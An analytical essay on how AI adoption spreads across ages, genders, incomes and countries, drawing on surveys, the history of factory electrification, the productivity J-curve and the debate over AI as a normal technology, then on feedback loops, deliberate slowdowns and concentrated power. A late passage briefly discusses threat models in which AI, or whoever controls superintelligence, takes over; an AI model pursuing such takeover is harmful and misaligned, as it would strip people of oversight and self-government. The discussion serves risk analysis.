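Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book that the rich adopt a new technology first, when it is expensive and works badly, and everyone else gets it later, when it works very well and costs almost nothing. The rich therefore pay to test the early versions. His examples included AIDS drugs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient a year when they worked badly and about $100 a year in poor countries once they worked well. He put the time between early and late adoption at about ten years and expected it to halve every decade, which would make it two or three years by now.

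The AIDS drugs did become cheap, partly through technical progress and partly because Indian companies made generic copies and campaigners fought for the right to sell them.

The opposite expectation goes back to 1970, when Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the "knowledge gap". When newspapers and broadcasters publish more about a subject, everyone may learn something, but better-educated people learn faster because they read more and already know the background, so the gap widens. Research on the "digital divide", a 1990s term for the gap between people with and without computers and the internet, added that as the gap in access closes, gaps in skill replace it, followed by gaps in what people get out of the technology.

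Both views could be right, since Kurzweil writes mainly about price and the others about benefit. The two views conflict over whether late adopters end up as well off as early ones.

### The age gap in chatbot use

The best figures for following one gap over time are in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
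| 18–29 | 55 percent | 66 percent |
| 30–49 | 41 percent | 61 percent |
| 50–64 | 25 percent | 42 percent |
| 65 and over | 12 percent | 23 percent |

Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 11 percentage points in both the youngest and oldest groups, so the gap between them stayed at 43 points. But the share of people using chatbots grew by a fifth among the young and nearly doubled among the old. As a result, the young went from being 4.6 times as likely as the old to use chatbots to 2.9 times as likely.

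The gap in points measures how many more old people than young people a government would shut out by moving a service to a chatbot. The gap was 43 in every hundred in both years, so on this measure the old have not caught up at all. The ratio measures how unevenly use is split between the two groups, and the split has become much more even. But a falling ratio is weak evidence of catching up, because it falls even if the later group stays the same number of years behind. Suppose two groups follow the same S-curve, with a growth constant of 0.6 a year, and one is always four years behind the other.

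| Year | Early group | Late group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 percent | 3 percent | 20 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 77 percent | 23 percent | 54 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 97 percent | 77 percent | 20 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 99.8 percent | 97 percent | 2 | 1.0 |

The gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks, the ratio of adoption rates only shrinks, and the delay never changes. The early group's odds, meaning its number of users for each non-user, also stay at 11 times the late group's. In Pew's figures, the odds for the young were 9.0 times those for the old in 2024 and 6.5 times in 2026. So older people gained some ground, if both groups will level off at the same adoption rate.

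This is less certain because Pew's 2026 question, unlike the 2024 one, probably left out people who had tried a chatbot once and dropped it. If more young people than old had done that, the new wording lowered the figure for young people more, and the true gap between young and old grew.

Kurzweil's claim is about the delay in years, and Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives enough yearly figures to estimate it. Among people aged 30 to 49, 41 percent used ChatGPT in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. People under 30 had passed each of those levels a little over a year earlier. The gap between the two groups fell from 17 points to 6 between 2025 and 2026, but the delay hardly changed. People over 65 reached 19 percent in 2026. A third of people under 30 were already using ChatGPT in 2023, so the delay for the oldest group is more than two years. It can't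 be more than three and a quarter years, because ChatGPT is no older than that.

A delay of two or three years is about what Kurzweil predicted, though he was comparing rich and poor rather than young and old. The delay also measures only when the oldest group reached 19 percent, and that group might level off well below 66 percent.

### The same tool, different gains

The gap between men and women in chatbot use has almost closed. In 2024, 39 percent of men and 28 percent of women had used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). By 2026, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women were using them, and equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT.

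Men and women still differ in how much they use chatbots and what they gain from them. Twenty-seven percent of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20 percent of women. Among those who use chatbots at all, the shares are 54 percent of men and 43 percent of women. Thirty-five percent of men and 25 percent of women say chatbots help their productivity, or about 70 percent of male users and 53 percent of female users. Men are also more confident in their ability to use them. Research on the digital divide predicts this pattern, but the gains are self-reported. METR's experiment with programmers showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, so some of the difference may be overconfidence.

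The age pattern is different when only chatbot users are counted. Users aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to use chatbots every day, at 56 percent, probably because more of them use chatbots at work. The share is about 47 percent among users under 30 and about 45 percent among those aged 50 to 64, then drops to 30 percent among users over 65. Confidence falls more steadily with age, from 47 percent of users under 30 to 26 percent of the oldest users.

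Poorer Americans are less likely to use chatbots, even though the leading ones have free versions. Pew Research Center found that 41 percent of lower-income adults use them, compared with 49 percent of middle-income and 66 percent of upper-income adults. Part of the reason is that 20 percent of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of upper-income adults. Among people who had heard of them, the shares who use them are about 51, 54 and 69 percent, which nearly closes the gap between lower and middle incomes but leaves most of the upper-income lead. Better-paid people are more likely to have desk jobs that a chatbot can help with, and a lower price would not change that.

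Evidence from Denmark also suggests that workers who were already better off adopted ChatGPT first. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in eleven occupations about a year after it came out. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. Users were already earning slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have caused that difference in pay. Many workers said their employer restricted ChatGPT or that they needed training first.

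Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Eurostat found that 11 percent of small firms and 41 percent of large ones used it in 2024, rising to 17 and 55 percent in 2025. The gap grew from 30 percentage points to 38, although large firms' rate fell from 3.7 to 3.2 times that of small firms. Some of the gap exists because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI, and large firms have more parts. If each team had an independent 5 percent chance of using AI, 5 percent of one-team firms would count as users, compared with 64 percent of twenty-team firms.

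### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. It bases these estimates on anonymous data from its own platforms, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the last from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). "Global North" means wealthy, industrialised countries and "Global South" means developing ones, regardless of latitude.

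| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8 percent | 16.2 percent | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes adoption in the North as growing more than twice as fast as in the South, which is true in percentage points. Proportionally, both have grown by about a quarter over the period the table covers. Countries at an early stage of the same S-curve would show this pattern, so the widening gap doesn't prove that the South is falling further behind in years. The pattern doesn't support Kurzweil either, since a shrinking delay should lower the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption. At its recent pace, the South would need about four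 years to reach the North's current level.

The world average of 18.8 percent implies that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and about two-thirds of its AI users. Most AI users therefore already live in developing countries, even though most people there do not use AI.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, average use rose from 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. Singapore, the leader, rose from 36 to 63 percent, widening its lead over the average in both percentage points and ratio. Use more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye.

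The countries that make AI are not the ones that use it most. Microsoft's ranking of AI use put the United Arab Emirates first in the spring, at 73.3 percent, and the United States 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3 percent. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between AI use and GDP, but GDP can't explain why Americans, who are richer than the French, use AI less.

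Microsoft's data is less reliable for the level of AI use than for trends. Its estimate for the United States, 31.3 percent, is far below Pew's 49 percent, even though it excludes people over 65, who use AI least. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that the method counts a single visit to any of 19 AI tools the same as daily use. It also notes that official Chinese statistics put use in China well above Microsoft's 16.4 percent. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

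Microsoft plans to include more services in its next report, which should raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. China has almost a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if its true share in the first quarter was 30 percent, the gap between North and South was about 9 points, not 12.

### People who cannot and people who will not

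Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in 2025, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use even free AI software, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 90 percent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's level of access and its newly connected people used AI at the same rate as those already online, the gap in AI use would fall from 12 percentage points to about 6. This suggests that internet access accounts for about half the gap, though the calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to build its estimates.

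Language accounts for some of the rest. Microsoft's 2025 report found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train on, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Lower prices can't remove this obstacle, but a better product can. Microsoft links a surge in ChatGPT use in South Korea to the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Use there rose from 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025 to 40.6 percent by the following June. The link is plausible but unproven, because government policy may also have helped and no comparable country went without the better model. Laos is now among the countries where AI use is growing fastest, with the share of its people using AI up about 31 percent since the first half of 2025.

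Americans who don't use chatbots mostly say they choose not to. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons.

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60 percent | 83 percent |
| Worried about how companies will use their personal information | 54 percent | 79 percent |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45 percent | 76 percent |
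| Don't know how to use them | 29 percent | 55 percent |
| Fear that others will judge them | 3 percent | 14 percent |

The survey did not list cost or a poor connection as reasons for not using chatbots, so it can't show how many people they keep out. It is also hard to separate people who refuse to use chatbots from people who can't. Thirteen percent of all adults, or about a quarter of non-users, had heard nothing about chatbots, so some of those who said they weren't interested probably didn't know what they were turning down. People who don't know how to use a chatbot might well want one if someone showed them how.

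Other people who refuse are well informed. More accurate models would resolve some doubts, but they wouldn't change the mind of someone who doesn't want to give a company their medical history. Everett Rogers's term for such people, "laggards", implies that they are slow to adopt the technology, when they have decided against it.

Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. If that 5 percent all started and nobody stopped, use among adults would rise from 49 to about 52 percent, or to about 60 percent if those who called it somewhat likely also started. People often misjudge what they will do, particularly when an employer or a bank may decide for them, but the answers suggest that the remaining half will be harder to win over than the first.

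People may also use a technology without welcoming it. Pew found that 48 percent of people under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 14 percent expect a positive one. They were also the age group most likely to expect AI to harm them personally. 37 percent expected harm and 20 percent expected to benefit. Among people over 65, 28 percent expected personal harm and a larger share were unsure. About 30 percent of chatbot users under 30 say chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about 9 percent of users over 65.

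Heavy use goes with optimism in other comparisons. Upper-income Americans use chatbots more than lower-income Americans and expect more personal benefit. The same is true of Asian Americans, 70 percent of whom use chatbots. Among them, 41 percent expect AI to be good for them, about twice the share who expect harm. Young people are the exception, since their heavier use doesn't come with more optimism. Pew's questions don't show why, but young people have most of their careers ahead of them, and many may use a tool they dislike because the people they compete with use it. A student who thinks chatbots are ruining essays is still at a disadvantage without one if everyone else uses them.

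The pessimistic theory also predicts that people who are already well off will be the ones who use a technology most to improve themselves. But according to Microsoft figures reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), users in the South turn to AI relatively more for learning and acquiring skills, while users in the North turn to it relatively more for information and recommendations. The South's users are a smaller and perhaps more studious minority, so this may change as more people there start using AI.

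### What a delay of a few years costs

If a technology improves faster and faster, a country that stays the same number of years behind falls further behind in quality. Suppose the technology doubles in quality every year, and one country always uses the version that another had four years ago. The later country is four doublings behind, so its version is a sixteenth as good. If the doubling time falls to six months, the same four years contain eight doublings, and its version is 1/256 as good.

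Kurzweil expects the delay to shrink too, and halving it to two years brings the difference back to sixteenfold. If the doubling time and the delay both keep halving, as he expects, late adopters stay the same proportion behind. They catch up only if the delay shrinks faster than the doubling time. They still gain enormously compared with their own past, because each doubling in the early country eventually reaches them.

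People who adopt chatbots late start with newer models. Someone who first opened ChatGPT in February 2026 got a far better model than any the public could use in 2022. They missed the practice that earlier users got, but faster progress can shrink that head start in skill, because tricks for getting good answers from an early model are often unnecessary with later ones.

Quality arrives later for people whom a technology serves less well, such as speakers of some languages. Microsoft reports that on a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from March 2023, scored about 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o, in August 2024, scored about 89 and 80 percent. Japanese speakers were therefore less than seventeen months behind, since GPT-4o scored higher in Japanese than GPT-3.5 Turbo had in English. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in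 English. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so as models improve, a test eventually hides any gap that might remain on harder problems.

The harm from a delay also depends on whether other people's gains reduce one's own. A vaccine protects a child just as well if richer children had it five years earlier, although some children will have died in the meantime. But when other farmers plant better seed, their larger harvests lower the price of everyone's crop. Suppose hybrid corn raises yields by 15 percent. The first farmers to plant it sell 15 percent more corn at almost the old price. Once most farmers have it, the price falls by, say, 15 percent. The farmers who switched then earn about 2 percent less than they did with the old seed, and those who didn't switch earn 15 percent less. The last farmer to switch gets better and cheaper seed than the first did, but it only makes up for most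 of the income lost to the lower corn price.

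## Whether society could absorb accelerating change

Vernor Vinge thought that technological progress without superhuman minds would end in "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took the idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age that would also be the end of progress. Stent acknowledged that an intelligence greater than ours would upset his forecast.

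Vinge also expected people to absorb ideas faster as the singularity approached. He recalled that in the mid-1960s a science-fiction writer could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he thought the lead was more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might be losing his imagination with age. The lag before countries adopt new machines has shrunk much more slowly, halving roughly every 65 years. If invention accelerates and adoption does not, a glut of inventions could build up even with superhuman machines doing the inventing.

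### Factories that waited for electricity

The best-known case of slow absorption is the electric motor. David (1990) found that motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving machinery in American factories in 1899. The share took about two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts it at nearly 80 percent by 1929.

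In a steam-powered factory, belts carried power to the machines from heavy overhead shafts. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) explains that when factories switched to electricity, owners at first replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. Many later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and the owner could rearrange one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concluded that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

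Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose an old steam factory spends $8 on wages, fuel and wood for each chair. A new electric factory would spend only $6 on running costs, but its building and motors would add $3, for a total of $9 a chair. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so it is cheaper to keep using it. Once cheaper electricity and better layouts bring the full cost of the electric chair down to $7.50, it makes financial sense to replace the old factory, even though it still works.

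In America that point came around the First World War. Large regional power companies cut the real price of electricity after 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. The country also needed enough architects and engineers who could design an electric factory, a skill that took years of practice on many kinds of plant.

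Manufacturing productivity, measured against labour and capital together, grew by less than 1 percent a year in the roughly three decades before 1919. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. By rough figures, the ratio of electric power to other power rose by about 15 percent a year both before and after 1919, so factories do not seem to have been switching to motors any faster. Productivity grew faster because owners had begun to use the motors differently, rebuilding their factories around them.

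### The dip before the gain

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that a firm adopting a broadly useful technology spends heavily on reorganising work, and that national accounts mostly miss this spending on things like new procedures and trained staff. This is why Syverson warned that early productivity figures would understate AI's effect and later ones overstate it. Over time, the error in measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

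Suppose a firm's thousand employees produce $100 million a year. For two years, 50 of them do nothing but redesign its work around a new computer system, so measured output falls to $95 million. In the third year they return to their jobs, and the new procedures raise output to $112 million. The official figures show productivity falling by 5 percent and then jumping by 18 percent, because they leave out the roughly $5 million a year of know-how the firm produced during the redesign. With that know-how included, productivity never fell, and the true gain was at most 12 percent, some of which was the return on the investment in know-how.

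*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses share prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of replacing its equipment, the method treats part of the difference as hidden know-how. The paper calculates that the know-how connected with computers and software put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure by the end of 2017. The estimate would be too high if investors overvalued technology firms, which is a serious worry for anyone who applies the method to AI now.

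The J-curve also can't show that a surge is coming, because a few years of flat productivity look the same whether firms are still learning to use a technology or the technology will never help them much.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods, the building of products and the adoption of those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so the largest effects on the economy will take decades. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new ways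 of doing business.

In a set of slides, Narayanan compared how many people used generative AI with how much they used it. When about 40 percent of American adults used it, it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using it. Even if AI had finished that work instantly, output per hour would have risen by less than 4 percent.

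Sam Altman came to share part of this view. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that in August he told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about how quickly AI would change things, because the economy "just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this because he thought it would make the transition smoother. The admission is notable because his company depends on fast adoption, but he was not talking about the pace of AI research.

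Narayanan and Kapoor had not changed their minds by 2026 either. Their list of that year's essays in *At a glance* includes one from June titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

### Agents and newcomers

The history of electric motors is a less useful guide if AI can do the reorganising. American industry needed years to train people who could design electric factories. If an AI agent learned to reorganise one insurance office well, its developer could run thousands of copies the next day. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. The hours people spend using AI would then be a poor measure of its effect, since agents could work without anyone watching.

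Agents would still need other people's consent. An agent might rewrite the insurance office's software over a weekend, but the managers would have to give it the customer records, the regulator might have to approve its pricing method, and customers would have to accept its decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also say the limits should lie there. Their forecast is partly a recommendation because it depends on people keeping these limits, and regulators can waive rules and firms in a hurry can skip checks.

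New firms, which have no old procedures to reorganise, could also replace firms that are slow to change. But in the chair example, the newcomer faces the same $9 cost as the owner of the old factory, and cannot undercut the old factory until the new method saves enough to cover the cost of starting from nothing. Customers can also be slow to switch. Senra's example was the video-rental chain Blockbuster, which people kept using after Netflix began sending DVDs by post in 1998. Netflix eventually won, but Blockbuster did not file for bankruptcy until 2010. Newcomers that sell to other businesses may win customers faster, because a business has more reason than a film-watcher to compare prices.

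A slow start is also a poor guide to what comes later. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that firms rush to adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be profitable, and that the resulting rise in productivity is fast and brief. He cites research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The history of American factories gives some support to both sides, since productivity grew slowly for thirty years and then surged. But even during the surge, growth was about 5 percent a year in one part of the economy, far short of an economic singularity.

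### Whose adoption each loop needs

A feedback loop slows down when people are slow to adopt something it depends on. The three loops behind most forecasts of a singularity depend on very different numbers of people.

| Loop | Who has to adopt each improvement | Time before it helps with the next one | Effect of slow public adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | a few AI companies | from almost none to several months | reduces the companies' income |
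| Chip making | chip designers, factories and builders of data centres | years | reduces demand for chips |
| The wider economy | most firms, many households and regulators | years to decades | slows the loop directly |

AI software research doesn't depend on the public adopting AI. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put a better AI system to work on its successor almost immediately, and that companies use their newest systems internally first, sometimes without outsiders knowing. By Anthropic's count, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. By comparison, American factories needed about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 percent electric power. AI companies have an advantage because their work is digital, they can often measure success quickly, and their staff know both the tool and the job. When METR estimated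 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, very few households were paying for AI.

Slow adoption could still affect this loop by reducing the money available to fund it. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, a company needs only enough income to run its chips and pay its staff. If r is below 1, or if experiments need more and more computing power, the company has to keep buying chips, and customers or investors eventually have to pay for them. Disappointing sales would therefore do the most damage to a loop that could not sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

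Chip making depends on a handful of firms, so consumers' habits have little effect on it. Its delays come from building factories and data centres, and AI can speed up chip design much more easily than factory construction. A fixed delay of this kind rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows very fast growth.

Slow adoption matters most in the wider economy. A growth explosion there requires machines to take over weak links such as care and construction, each with its own customers, rules and working habits. Some forecasts of explosive growth also rely on higher output to pay for more research, and output rises only when people use what researchers invent. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. Slow adoption could therefore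 prevent an economic singularity for decades while doing almost nothing to stop an intelligence explosion in software.

### Slowing down on purpose

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of adults agreed, while 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 percent held this view. The share was 64 percent among adults under 30, the age group most likely to be content with the pace.

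Most Americans also distrust the institutions most likely to slow AI. In Pew's survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and about six in ten doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

Local votes have had a more direct effect. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes affect the loop that runs through chips and buildings, but not the computers that AI companies already own, and a company can look for another town.

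That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the software loop in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, along with outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

Such a wait has little effect on a slow loop but a large effect on a fast one. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the last. The fifth generation arrives after about 23 months, and under the equation, infinitely many more follow within the next three weeks. With a wait of two and a half months between generations, the fifth arrives after about 33 months, and from then on fewer than five can arrive each year.

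Someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could get round the rule with many small improvements or with better tools for the same model. Governments would also need ways to check that their rivals were waiting. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop these methods before they are needed, and suggest limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

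Smith thinks that slowing AI would achieve little. He calculates that halving the pace of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from about 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe that anyone could arrange one. A slowdown is supposed to help research on making AI do what people want, but he thinks this research would fall behind as soon as the explosion came. His arithmetic is right for a slowdown that only lengthens the timeline. A fixed wait between generations of AI would also limit how steep the explosion could become, which would leave that research more time between generations. But if each generation were twice as capable as the last, nearly five generations a year would still multiply ability almost thirtyfold, so his worry remains.

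Other opponents worry that measures to slow AI would themselves do harm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing tools to slow AI, concede that a government could use them against every company except a favourite, and that delay has drawbacks, such as later medical cures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Vinge considered prevention hopeless but thought people could influence how the change began. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and warned that nobody may know which push is the right one.

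A wait of two or three months would be least disruptive if introduced before the loop speeds up, while it is still a small part of each generation. But the evidence that anyone needs the wait is also weakest then.

### Great ability in few hands

Altman's gratitude for inertia makes sense if AI companies and the public move at similar speeds. If the companies move much faster, slow adoption means that only a few people have the new abilities. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They worry that AI could take over, and also that the people who control superintelligence could.

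Chan and colleagues explain why existing safeguards might fail. Courts, rival companies and other states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A group with secret access to a far better system could use it to persuade key officials, and a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rulers have also always needed enough soldiers and clerks willing to carry out their orders, and automation removes that restraint.

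The spread of AI to other developers would help preserve these checks. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay is short now, but if progress became ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's rate.

Slow adoption can also weaken defences more than threats. A virus spreads by itself, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Even if AI sped up the design of both equally, the vaccine would still arrive later. Cyber attacks and defences are more evenly matched, since software can deliver both, though organisations are often slow to install the defences they already have.

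Institutions that adopt AI late can be overwhelmed by people who adopt it early. Suppose a property company uses AI to send a town's planning office a thousand well-argued letters in an afternoon, and the office has four people to read them. This doesn't require superhuman AI. The office's procedures may be sensible for the number of letters it used to get. It might keep up if it used AI to sort and check the letters, but the staff would first need permission, money and some reason to trust the system.

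MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all such problems to a future superintelligence, because some decisions would come early and be hard to reverse. Examples include who owns newly valuable resources in space and whether AI systems that might deserve moral consideration should have rights. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to write emergency plans in advance and to give citizens and watchdogs good AI tools for detecting abuses.

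It is hard to know what to prepare for. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They recommend resilience, which means building institutions that can respond quickly to surprises instead of planning for particular ones. The planning office, for example, would gain more from the power to hire staff and buy software within weeks than from a correct forecast about letters. Laws granting such powers can take years to pass, so institutions have to seek them early.
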